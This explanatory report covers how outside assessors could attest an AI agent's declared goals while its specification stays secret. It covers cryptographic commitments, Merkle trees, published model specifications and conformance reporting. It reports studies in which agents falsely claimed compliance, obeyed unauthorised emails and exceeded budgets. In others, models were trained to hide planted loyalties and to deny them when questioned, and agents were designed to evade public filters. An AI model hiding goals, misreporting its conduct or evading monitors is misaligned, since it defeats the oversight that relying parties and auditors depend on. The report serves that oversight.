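# Third-party attestation of an AI agent's declared goals without full disclosure of its specification

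## What is declared, what is kept secret and what has to be shown

An attestation of an AI agent's declared goals is a statement, signed by someone other than the agent's developer, that the developer's claims about the agent's aims and limits are true of a particular system, based on stated evidence. Attestations are needed because developers often describe an agent in a few public sentences and keep its full instructions private.

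An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works towards an objective over many steps and acts through tools, for example by sending emails, editing files or placing orders. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, an agent also adapts to the results of its actions, unlike a chatbot that answers one message at a time. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a product as an agent if it operates with little human oversight, breaks a high-level objective into subgoals, can change its environment, and copes with under-specified instructions. It documents 30 widely used agents, but the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Nearly all of the 30 ran on models from three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so the company that writes an agent's instructions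 is often not the company that trained the model.

An attestation involves three parties. The developer runs the agent and writes its specification, which describes how the agent should behave. The developer need not have trained the underlying model. The assessor is an outside party that examines the evidence and signs a statement about it. The relying party is the person, company or other agent that uses that statement to make a decision.

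### A purchasing agent

An agent that buys components for a manufacturer might have a specification of 64 clauses, including the highest price the buyer will pay and the rules for spotting fraudulent sellers. The developer shows none of these clauses to outsiders. It tells sellers only that the agent seeks the lowest total cost for its buyer, favours no seller, never misstates facts and never passes one seller's bid to another. These four statements are the declared goals. The sellers are the relying parties, since each has to decide whether to send the agent a serious bid.

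Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly the same arrangement, in which each buyer agent received a budget, an instruction to get the lowest possible price, and a rule against revealing the budget unless necessary.

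### Where a specification acts

A specification can act in three places, and an outsider's chances of checking it differ a good deal between them.

The earliest is training. A company that trains a model may write down how the model should behave and use the document to produce or grade training examples. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such documents. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research institute GovAI, Chan notes that developers write these documents mainly for human readers and that the model may not have access to the text once it is deployed.

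The system prompt is the text that the model receives before the user's first message. Companies put their policies there, along with operational details such as the list of tools the agent can call.

A filter is a program outside the model that inspects messages or proposed actions and stops those that break a rule. Some filters are themselves language models. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had a second model read the conversation and the company's policy and send corrections back to the agent. The share of simulated airline service tasks that the agents completed in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model.

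The purchasing agent involves all three. Its 64 clauses are in the system prompt, a filter blocks any order above the price ceiling, and another company trained the model to its own specification.

A prompt is a string of characters, so anyone with two copies can compare them, and a hash function makes this possible even when the copies are in different places. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across company boundaries, a monitor compares the hash of the system prompt with the hash of the approved prompt before the agent's model runs, and refuses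 the request if they differ. The same method works for a filter, which is also a file.

That design exists as a simulation, and its monitor runs in the same process as everything else and signs nothing. This is reasonable inside one program, where nobody needs convincing. A seller on the other side of a negotiation would need the result in a form that the developer could not have made up, and the usual tool for that is a digital signature. This is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if the message changes. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) states the normal security requirement, which is that even someone who has many signed messages cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new one. A signature therefore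 establishes who vouched for a message, but not whether the message is true. If the developer holds the key, the seller has only the developer's word, in a form that the developer cannot later deny.

Training produces the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and no known procedure can recover the text of the specification from them. An assessor can hash the weights to establish which model is running, but the hash does not show which specification the trainers used.

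In a well-known near-exception from late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to output a long description of Claude's values that was not part of its system prompt (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Weiss regenerated the passage ten times and found no deviation except a dropped parenthetical, which is hard to explain if the model invented the text. Even so, Willison held off writing about it until Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed it. Gizmodo quotes her as saying the output was "based on a real document", and Anthropic published the full text in January 2026. So a model can sometimes reproduce a training text, perhaps closely, but an outsider with only the output could not have told how complete or accurate it was. Settling that took a statement from the developer, whose statements an attestation is supposed to check.

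### Why developers withhold the text, and why outsiders still want assurance

The most obvious reason for secrecy is commercial, because anyone who sees a good system prompt can copy the developer's work without effort. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) treats system prompts as proprietary knowledge and considers it unrealistic to make developers open their agents to public audit.

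A negotiating agent has a further reason for secrecy, because a seller who knew a purchasing agent's price ceiling would bid just below it. In 9,840 negotiations between language models, Liang and Xu found that the level of patience set in the prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how buyer and seller split the gains. Both sides knew these settings, so the figure measures how much the prompt affects the outcome and is little evidence of how much concealment helps, though the benefit of concealing a price ceiling seems clear without an experiment.

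Some rules also stop working once the people they target can read them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of selecting tax returns for audit and air travellers for extra screening, where full openness would help people evade the rule. The purchasing agent's fraud rules are similar. Chan likewise points out that publishing a list of monitoring metrics could help attackers get round a model's safety filters.

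None of this gives a seller a reason to believe the developer. A seller who sends a bid reveals information that a rival would want, and cannot tell from outside whether the agent keeps bids confidential or quietly leaks them. Jin and colleagues describe the general danger that a developer advertises safety measures but does not run them.

Well before language models became commercial products, Kroll and colleagues argued that disclosing a system's rules is often unnecessary, because computer science offers other ways to show that a process followed its rules. They also considered disclosure insufficient, because people can still wonder whether the disclosed rule was the one that decided their own case. They proposed designing systems that prove "procedural regularity", meaning that every decision came from one announced set of rules, applied consistently, even if part of the rules stays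 hidden. Their tools included cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, though they noted that proving a rule was applied consistently doesn't show that the rule is a good one.

The question took its present form for AI in April 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed that developers move from ethics principles to verifiable claims. It defined these as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments. A promise to act in line with society's interests is too vague for any test to refute. "Never passes one seller's bid to another" is much better, since a single leaked bid would refute it. "Seeks the lowest total cost" falls in between until someone defines total cost.

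The report gave three reasons why claims should be checkable. People affected by AI should be able to scrutinise what developers say, checkable claims let users and governments raise their standards, and without such claims competitors have an incentive to cut corners that nobody can see. The report then set out ten mechanisms, grouped under institutions, software and hardware. In the first, third-party auditing, an independent auditor gets privileged, secure access to private material and assesses whether the developer's claims about it are accurate, which is the central idea of attestation under secrecy. Brundage and colleagues pointed to aviation and nuclear safety as models for structuring such an assessment, because engineers in those fields set out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. They also conceded that nobody had yet established good practice for auditing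 AI systems and that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

### The four things to show

A full attestation of the purchasing agent would have to show four things. First, the developer has fixed the text of the 64 clauses and cannot swap it later without detection. Second, the agent that deals with sellers runs on that text. Third, the agent's behaviour follows the text, a property known as conformance. Fourth, the agent pursues no hidden goal, meaning an aim that the declared goals leave out, whether someone planted it or it arose in training.

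The later items depend on the earlier ones. For example, if the developer can change the prompt after an assessor has spent a week testing the agent, the results may no longer apply to the agent in use. However, each item can hold even if the next one fails.

A commitment, which is a short value computed from the text and a random number, can fix the 64 clauses without revealing them, but it doesn't show that the agent is using that text. The developer might commit to 64 clauses and load a prompt with 65. A mismatch can also occur without bad faith on the developer's part. Chan recalls that an unauthorised change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok led to a run of antisemitic comments in July 2025.

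An agent may also fail to do what its instructions require. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 simulated office tasks, each under a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Programs checked that required actions had happened and forbidden ones had not, and a trial passed only if every check succeeded. The best of thirty model configurations, based on Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of trials. Some agents carried out a required check and then acted against its result. Others followed an email from someone with no authority under the handbook, and some reported that they had complied when they had not. Assessors therefore have good reason to give very little weight to an agent's account of its own conduct.

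The purchasing agent would probably score above 36%. Its 64 clauses may run to far fewer pages than a handbook, and when Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion per trial, the leaders' scores roughly doubled. But sellers need the agent to keep their bids confidential every time. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which used models that are now well out of date, some buyer agents agreed to prices above the budget in their prompts.

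Filters leave the same gap. Jin and colleagues built a system in which secure hardware proves that a public filter ran on each response of a private agent. One filter they tried caught only 54% of the unsafe material in their test set. A malicious developer could also study the public filter and design an agent to evade it, so Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their proof as a proof of safety.

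Even if the agent conforms perfectly to its specification, a hidden goal could still be in either of two places. One is the secret text itself. Clause 40 might require the agent to prefer a seller in which the developer owns shares, and an agent that followed it would conform. Proof that the text is in use does not rule out such a clause. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a hardware proof that private code ran cannot, on its own, convince anyone that the code has a particular trustworthy property. Somebody has to read the clauses, or the developer has to prove something about them.

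An undeclared preference could also be in the model's weights, where reading the clauses would not reveal it. The sixty-four clauses leave many choices open, such as which seller the agent approaches first or whom it invites to improve an offer, and a preference from training could affect those choices without breaking any clause. Chan likewise concludes that adherence to a published specification does not rule out a secret loyalty, because no developer would write one into the document.

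In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how hard such a preference is to find. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them further to avoid admitting to the behaviour when questioned. An automated investigator then examined each model and submitted ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in 58% when it also had the best additional tool. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might well find more. However, it was told that there was a planted behaviour to find, and it succeeded if any one of its ten guesses was right. An assessor of the purchasing agent would not know whether there was anything to find, and would have to give a single answer.

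## What model cards, system cards and published specifications let an outsider check

Before paying for an assessment, a seller would look at what companies already publish about their AI systems. The most common document is the model card, a short text that gives a trained model's intended uses, test scores and known limits. A system card is longer, covers a whole product or a major release, and consists mostly of results from the company's pre-launch safety tests. Chan mentions, for example, that the GPT-5 system card includes OpenAI's tests of whether the model respects the order of priority among its instructions. A seller could learn a fair amount about the model inside the purchasing agent from its card, but the card would not cover the buyer's 64 clauses.

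Published specifications deal more directly with goals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. The top two are root rules, which nobody can override, and system rules, which only OpenAI can set. Instructions from businesses that build on the model rank next, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines, which context alone can override. Anthropic's counterpart, Claude's Constitution, explains values at length and includes some fairly definite statements, such as that Claude sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true.

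According to Chan, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a specification. Google DeepMind once wrote rules for a research chatbot called Sparrow, but Chan finds it unclear whether they still apply to the company's models. xAI has published system prompts for its Grok models, but no specification.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their models with systemic risk, a class that includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, the report must describe how the company intends the model to operate. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) lists the four required items: the model's principles, the order of priority among principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt. The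 Code requires companies to file this specification with the AI Office, so a seller would not normally see it.

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains about goals | Exact version? | Who has checked it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The organisation that releases the model | Intended uses and some safety claims, seldom any aims | Names the model, but no product built on it | Its authors; outsiders can rerun public benchmarks | Prompts, tools and filters that others add |
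| System card | The company that trained the model or sells the product | Test results for particular behaviours | Names a model or product as of its launch | The company, sometimes with outside testers | Behaviours without a test, changes after launch |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI | Detailed rules, examples and an order of priority | Dated text, no particular model | OpenAI, with its own test suite | System messages, finer internal policies, filters |
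| Claude's Constitution | Anthropic | Values and principles, explained at length | Successive texts, no particular model | Anthropic; Weiss's extraction from Claude Opus 4.5 is partial outside evidence | Instructions that a business adds in its own prompt |
| Published system prompt | The company that runs the product | The instructions themselves, mixed with operational details | Belongs to one product, can change any day | Outsiders can compare it with prompts they extract | Training and filters |
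| Specification filed under Measure 7.1 | A company that trains a model with systemic risk | Principles, priorities, refusal topics, system prompts | Part of a report on one model | The AI Office can question it | Prompts of other businesses that build on the model |

None of these documents would contain the purchasing agent's 64 clauses. The filing under Measure 7.1 comes closest, because Chan argues that a company must include the prompts of all its own products that use the model. He uses Grok 4 to show why one prompt is not enough. Its chat prompt told the model to take a truth-seeking, non-partisan view of loaded political questions, but the prompt for business customers did not. He thinks the Code probably doesn't cover other businesses' prompts, since the company that trained the model cannot foresee them. He also reads the requirement as meant to help the AI Office judge systemic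 risks, such as loss of control or assistance with weapons. A clause that steers orders to a friendly seller is not a systemic risk, even if it is dishonest.

Chan suggests how the AI Office could notice omissions in a specification, and outsiders can use the same method on a published one. A company that tests its model for sycophancy presumably intends the model not to flatter people, so its specification should mention that. Advertisements about how long a model can work alone point to intentions about autonomy. If users have extracted a system prompt that differs widely from the one on file, the company may not be using the filed version.

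### Which version a document describes

OpenAI publishes each version of its Model Spec at a dated address and keeps the source in a public repository (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*), so anyone can find out what the text was on a given day. It is much harder to find out which model follows which version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes to the Spec and changes to models in separate entries. It lists no change to the Spec between December 2025 and August 2026, while ChatGPT users moved through versions of GPT-5.3, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6.

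The mismatch is partly deliberate. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it aims to keep the Spec about zero to three months ahead of its models' present behaviour. When it revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026, it said that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. So if ChatGPT breaks a rule in the Spec, that does not show that OpenAI made a false statement. Describing intended behaviour is reasonable for a document that guides training, but it makes the Spec a poor basis for an attestation about any particular system.

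Small edits can matter too. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October revision, which reorganised the text around five values. According to the changelog, as reported in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the rule on controlling and disclosing side effects became a user-level principle. In the 2025 version of the scheme, users and businesses could explicitly override defaults at that level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new wording similar in philosophy and practice, but a company that told its customers "our agent follows OpenAI's rule on side effects" would still need to give the date of the version it meant.

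Even an exact model name doesn't identify every setting that a model runs with. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 and mistakenly lowered the "Extended" setting as well, an error it corrected on 4 February. During those 25 days, anyone relying on earlier tests of the Extended setting was using results from a different configuration with the same name.

### What the AI Agent Index found

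Developers document agents much less thoroughly than models. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents in their index. Entries were most often empty for the business products that most resemble the purchasing agent (66%, against 44% for chat products). Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card about the agent itself (one of the paper's case studies gives the number as two). The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and they found documented outside testing for only three.

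An empty entry means the researchers found nothing public, though the company may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers did no testing of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index omits everything launched after 2025.

One of its case studies covers HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. A business that does so cannot inspect the underlying model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every use the business will make of the agent. Any assessor of the purchasing agent would run into the same difficulty, and would get about half of the answer by questioning only one of the two companies.

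### How many published claims an outsider can check

Even when a developer publishes a document, outsiders may be unable to check its claims. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Chaudhury used a six-field rubric made for the study to assess whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released alongside it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable.

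Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and 61 claims is a small sample. Even if the claims were chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. But that whole range is low, and the reasons for failure are more useful than the percentage. The main reasons were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and lack of access to the context in which the developer ran the evaluation.

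These problems call for different remedies. A developer can clarify ambiguous wording and complete the protocol without disclosing anything secret. For example, it could define "total cost" for the purchasing agent. A developer that keeps its specification secret restricts access on purpose, and the usual remedy is to have an assessor read it. But even an assessor who reads all 64 clauses can't confirm a claim that has no settled meaning.

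Mahule's companion study, *From Claims to Compliance*, used a looser standard and got a better result. Mahule used a three-point scale to rate 412 claims from 68 model cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face and 24 reports from the HELM benchmark project. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest were in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Declared goals mostly resemble safety claims, so the safety figures are probably the better guide to what a seller should expect.

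### Chan's proposal for reporting conformance

In his post on adherence, Chan tries to improve this record by asking companies that publish a specification to report how far their models follow it. For every behaviour in the specification, the system card would give a test result or explain why there is none. After launch, the company would regularly publish further results and keep a list of significant violations, with the cause of each and the company's response.

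Under the Model Spec, models should act within an agreed scope of autonomy. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, covers sandboxing and avoiding destructive actions on data, but Chan found no clear test of whether the model pauses for approval when it should. A reader who compares the two documents cannot tell whether OpenAI ran no such test or ran one and left it out.

Under the other half of the proposal, companies would describe their process for making models follow the specification, for instance who is responsible for it and whether employees may report serious breaches. They might also say whether they plan to let hardware sign a statement that the published system prompt is the one in use. Evidence about process is useful because some violations are hard to see from outside, such as when a model manipulates a person who may never notice.

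Chan raises most of the objections himself. Companies could misreport their results or fail to follow the processes they describe. A score of 95%, or the difference between 95% and 98%, may mean little because some behaviours are harder to instil than others. Two companies' scores may not be comparable even if they use the same name for a behaviour. Companies also often have commercial reasons to hide the most informative details, such as how they generate their training data.

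The most serious objection Chan raises is that reporting conformance could make the specifications worse. A company under pressure to show high conformance can raise its score by training the model better, but also by making the rule vaguer or deleting it. Chan answers that companies may still pursue a difficult behaviour internally and publish it once they have succeeded. That seems optimistic, because the public would then learn of a goal only after the company had met it, and would never see the failures.

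Nobody has yet shown that this happens. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 Spec have obvious answers and so give no guidance in hard cases, which is at least the kind of vagueness Chan worries about. OpenAI had released tests for conformance to the Spec seven months earlier, but that timing is not evidence that the tests caused the easy examples. OpenAI's written standard, which works against vagueness, is that a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rules. An outsider could measure this by giving two people the same rule and the same fifty answers and counting how often they agree. If agreement fell from one version to the next while the conformance score rose, that would be a bad sign.

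For agents like the purchasing agent, Chan also briefly suggests that businesses building on a model could publish their own specifications. He thinks these might be more useful than the model company's, because a business knows its field and can say how the agent should handle particular cases. A business also has more to lose from publication than the model company does, as the price ceiling shows.

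### Four kinds of claim

A developer that keeps the text of its specification secret can still make claims about it that available evidence could settle. It helps to sort these claims by the evidence they need.

A claim about the text, such as "no clause names a seller", concerns the words of the specification. Anyone with access to the whole text can settle it by reading, and a single contrary clause refutes it. The claim still needs careful wording, because a clause that prefers suppliers within 40 kilometres of a certain town names no seller but may apply to only one company. "No clause favours a seller" would cover that case, but the assessor would then have to judge a clause's effect as well as read its words.

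A claim about use, such as "Every message that sellers received this quarter came from an agent with this text in its prompt," links a text to a running system. An outsider can't check such a claim by reading the text, so the evidence has to come from the machine that runs the agent or from someone who controls that machine.

A developer that makes a claim about an agent's behaviour has to state which situations the claim covers, what counts as a failure, what failure rate it accepts, and how many trials it ran to support that rate. A claim that the agent never does something sets the acceptable rate at zero, which testing can refute but not establish. Testing can support a weaker claim, such as that the agent does it in at most 1 in 1,000 negotiations under specified conditions.

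Claims of absence are the hardest to check. The evidence for "The agent pursues no aim that we have not declared" is never clearly complete, because nobody knows the full list of aims to look for. OpenAI makes a similar claim in the "No other objectives" section of its Spec, where it commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Reading the Spec cannot confirm this, because the claim is about what OpenAI intends in training. An assessor can attest the narrower claim that a search of a stated kind and length found nothing. The value of that attestation depends on how often the same search finds an aim that someone has deliberately planted.

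### A promise about text that nobody outside can read

OpenAI has made a public claim about text it does not disclose. It can insert system messages into a conversation to steer the model, and the Model Spec warns that businesses building on the model may not know these messages exist or what they contain. In the March 2026 post, the company promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity" or related principles.

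This is mainly a claim about text, so someone with access to every system message could check much of it. The word "intentionally" makes that harder, because a reader can see that a message slants the model's answers but not why an employee wrote it. The October 2025 Spec has a version that is easier to check, in which customisation should never override any principle above the guideline level. This version does not depend on intention, and it covers objectivity, which OpenAI classes as a user-level default, above a guideline. But it has an exception for legal compliance that the post's summary omits, and an outsider cannot know how many instructions that exception allows.

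On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. The release notes describe the change briefly but do not include the new text. OpenAI treats tone as a matter for guidelines, so the change as described keeps the promise, but outsiders cannot check whether the description is complete without reading the prompt.

An assessor could sign a narrower statement. It might say that on a given date the assessor read every system message then in use in ChatGPT, and that none told the model to favour or avoid a factual or political conclusion, apart from a stated number that named laws required. The assessor could check most of this by reading the messages, but would need separate evidence that OpenAI had handed over all those in use.

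### The purchasing agent's declarations, rewritten

Each of the purchasing agent's four declared goals needs at least one claim about the text and one about behaviour. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Declared goal | Claim about the text | Claim about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the lowest total cost | Total cost means price plus freight plus duty, and no clause gives another ground for choosing among qualified sellers | In 1,000 simulated tenders the agent chooses the cheapest qualified bid in at least 98% |
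| Favours no seller | No clause names a seller or relies on a feature that only one known seller has | When a tester swaps the sellers' names on identical bids, the choice changes in at most 1% of tenders |
| Never misstates facts | No clause tells the agent to assert something false, including about its budget or rival bids | In 1,000 negotiations at most two contain a statement that contradicts the agent's own records |
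| Never passes on a bid | One clause forbids disclosing a bid or its terms, and no clause makes an exception | In 3,000 negotiations with a distinctive price planted in each bid, no planted price reaches another seller |

Writing the claims out this way exposes questions that were easy to miss in the original sentences. In the first row, the meaning of "qualified" depends on the fraud rules, and a developer could hide a preference in those rules, so the claim in the second row has to cover them too. For the third row, the developer has to decide which bluffs are misstatements of fact before anyone counts failures. An agent that says "I have a better offer" when it has none is misstating a fact, but people will disagree about one that says "this is as far as I will go" and then goes further.

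The last row has a similar problem. Suppose one seller bids 9.40 and the agent immediately asks another for 9.39. The agent passes the test because it hasn't revealed a planted price, but the second seller can now guess the first seller's bid almost exactly. The developer could forbid requests for a specific price while other bids are open, or it could admit that the agent gives sellers a rough idea of how their bids compare. Either would be fair, and a seller would want to know which the developer has chosen.

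All four rows share the claim about use, which is that for a stated period, every message to a seller came from one named model version, with the assessed text in its prompt and the assessed filter switched on. Without this claim, a seller cannot tell whether the rest of the table applies to the agent that reads its bid.

A claim that the agent has no undeclared aims has to be more limited. An assessor read all 64 clauses and found no aim beyond the declared ones, then spent a stated number of days testing the agent for preferences the text does not mention and found none. The developer did not train the model and can add little about its weights, so any stronger assurance about them would have to come from the company that trained it.

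### When an exact claim gives away the secret

Chaudhury's results support exact wording, but the need for secrecy limits how exact a declaration can be. If the developer declares that the agent never pays more than 12.40 per unit, the claim is clear and easy to test, but sellers also learn from it what to bid. It means only that the ceiling is no higher than 12.40, but sellers will guess that the ceiling is exactly 12.40 because the developer had no other reason to pick that number. A looser bound, such as 20.00, would reveal less but would also be of less interest.

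Claims that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose sellers know that the ceiling is between 10.00 and 20.23, which leaves 1,024 possible values in steps of one cent. A true answer to "is it below 15.12?" halves the range, and ten such answers are enough to find the exact figure, because 2^10 is 1,024. A developer who agrees to have one new claim about the ceiling attested each month could reveal the exact figure within a year without stating it.

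Probability gives a simple test for whether a claim leaks. If *c* is a possible ceiling, then by Bayes' rule

P(*c* | claim) = P(*c*) × P(claim | *c*) / P(claim).

When the claim is equally likely to be true whatever the ceiling is, P(claim | *c*) equals P(claim), so the two cancel and sellers learn nothing about the ceiling. "No clause names a seller" meets this condition, but "Never pays more than 12.40" does not, because it is false for every ceiling above 12.40.

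The developer can often leave the ceiling's value out of a claim and keep the part that matters to sellers. A seller has no right to know the ceiling but does have an interest in fair treatment. The developer could claim that one ceiling applies to all sellers in a tender, that it is fixed by the developer before the first bid arrives, and that the filter blocks any order above it. An assessor can check this by reading the relevant clauses and testing the filter. The claim is equally plausible whether the ceiling is 11 or 19, so it does not help a seller guess which.

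Published tests can also reveal confidential values. The developer should describe the trials so that others can reproduce a behavioural claim, but test bids clustered around 12.40 would reveal the ceiling as surely as the claim would. The assessor can avoid this by drawing test prices from a wide range and publishing the range, or by stating prices relative to the ceiling, such as 5% above it.

Fraud rules are harder to disclose, because almost any specific detail helps fraudsters. If the developer says that the agent rejects sellers whose bank account is less than 30 days old, a fraudster knows to wait a month. The developer could instead say that the rules use only payment and delivery records and never a seller's nationality. Fraudsters would still learn which records matter, but not what to change in them, and an honest seller may well find this information useful.

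A developer's refusal to make a claim is also informative. If other purchasing agents come with an attested statement that no clause names a seller, and this developer declines to make one, sellers will conclude that clause 40 names a seller. They ought to be able to conclude this, which is a good reason for relying parties to ask every developer for the same list of claims.

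## Fixing a secret specification with a cryptographic commitment

An assessor may confirm on Monday that no clause names a seller, but the developer could add one on Tuesday. Sellers therefore need a way to tell whether a text the developer produces later is the one the assessor read. A cryptographic commitment provides this without showing them the text. Balan and colleagues explain that a party can use one to prove that it knew something before a certain event, or that its message did not depend on information that came out later.

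### Making and opening a commitment

The developer first puts the specification into a standard form. Otherwise a changed line ending or a curly quotation mark would change the hash, and an honest developer could fail its own check a year later. The standard form must set the character encoding, the line endings and the order of the parts, and state which files belong to the specification. For the purchasing agent, these would be the 64 clauses, the list of tools and the filter's rules. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) includes a similar step in its proposed method for auditing services that use customers' private documents to answer questions. Before the audit period begins, the provider publishes a hash of its prompt template and several other components. It also publishes a hash of the privacy settings and the audit period, so that it cannot renegotiate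 them afterwards.

The developer then draws a random number *r* of 256 bits and computes the commitment

*c* = H(*r* || *s*)

where *s* is the specification in standard form, || means that the second string follows directly after the first, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The developer publishes *c*, which is only 32 bytes long, in a place where someone else records the date. It stores *r* and *s*, which together are the opening, somewhere safe. To open the commitment, the developer hands over both, either to everyone or to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement. Whoever receives them computes the hash again and compares it with the published value.

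The length of *r* has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise the developer could claim that the first clause was part of the random number, and open the same commitment to a text that begins at clause 2.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on certifying private AI models, requires two properties of a commitment. Hiding means that *c* leaks nothing about the text. Binding means that nobody can feasibly open the same *c* to two different texts. With SHA-256, binding depends on how hard it is to find two inputs with the same hash, which takes about 2^128 attempts by the best general method known. Hiding depends on *r*, because someone who guesses the text correctly still cannot confirm the guess without also guessing 256 random bits. (Strictly, this assumes that the hash function behaves like a random one, which cryptographers generally accept for this use.)

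The paper's example is an insurance company that passes an audit with one model and might then serve customers with another. In the paper's workflow, the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model. That order is risky for a specification because a developer that has seen the test cases can write clauses to suit them. The purchasing agent's developer should therefore commit before the assessor chooses the tests.

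### Why the random number is necessary

If the developer leaves out *r* and hashes only a clause that reads "concede at most N per cent", where N is a whole number from 0 to 100, a seller who knows the wording can find N by hashing all 101 versions and seeing which one matches. A laptop can do this in well under a second. A slower hash function would not help much, since even at a minute per guess the seller would have the answer in less than two hours. With *r* included, the seller would have to search through 101 × 2^256 combinations.

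The full text of 64 clauses is much harder to guess than one sentence. But a former employee, or anyone who has extracted an earlier version of the prompt, may know all of the text except one new figure, and would again need at most 101 guesses to find it.

Some designs deliberately omit the random number. In *Hashmarks*, a proposal for testing AI on sensitive knowledge, experts hash the correct answers and developers hash their model's answers to see whether the two match. A secret random number would prevent developers from making this comparison, but without one, short answers are vulnerable to guessing. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* uses a plain hash for the prompt template, which it treats as publishable. The purchasing agent's clauses are both short and secret, so they need the random number.

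The developer should also draw a new *r* each time it commits. With the same *r*, an unchanged text would produce an unchanged commitment, so sellers could see when the developer revised its instructions. They might infer something about the price ceiling from a revision made the week after a jump in steel prices. With a new *r* each time, the developer can publish a new commitment every Monday whether or not the text has changed, and outsiders can't tell which weeks included a revision.

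### Revealing one clause

With a single commitment to the whole text, the developer can't prove what one clause says without revealing the rest. To show sellers only the confidentiality clause, the developer can use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes of the individual clauses into one.

The developer hashes each of the 64 clauses together with its own random number. It then joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 32 values. It repeats this until only one value remains. This value is called the root, and the developer publishes it as the commitment.

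Suppose that clause 23 forbids the agent to disclose a bid or its terms. To reveal it, the developer hands over the clause, its random number and six other hashes. A seller hashes the clause and then combines the result with the six hashes in turn:

| Step | The developer supplies the hash for | The result covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clause 24 | Clauses 23–24 |
| 2 | Clauses 21–22 | Clauses 21–24 |
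| 3 | Clauses 17–20 | Clauses 17–24 |
| 4 | Clauses 25–32 | Clauses 17–32 |
| 5 | Clauses 1–16 | Clauses 1–32 |
| 6 | Clauses 33–64 | All 64 clauses |

If the last result equals the published root, clause 23 was in the committed text. Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the six in the proof take 192 bytes. The proof grows with the logarithm of the number of clauses, so a specification of 1,024 clauses would need only ten hashes.

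Each clause needs its own random number, as the first row of the table shows. The seller receives the hash of clause 24. If that clause contained the price ceiling and was hashed without a random number, the seller could find the ceiling by trying every plausible price. Sharing one number across all the clauses would not prevent this, because the developer has to reveal that number along with clause 23. The developer can derive all 64 numbers from one master key instead of storing each one.

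The tree also fixes the position of each clause. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) calls this property positional binding and proposes committing to AI models the same way. Position matters in a specification if, for example, later clauses override earlier ones.

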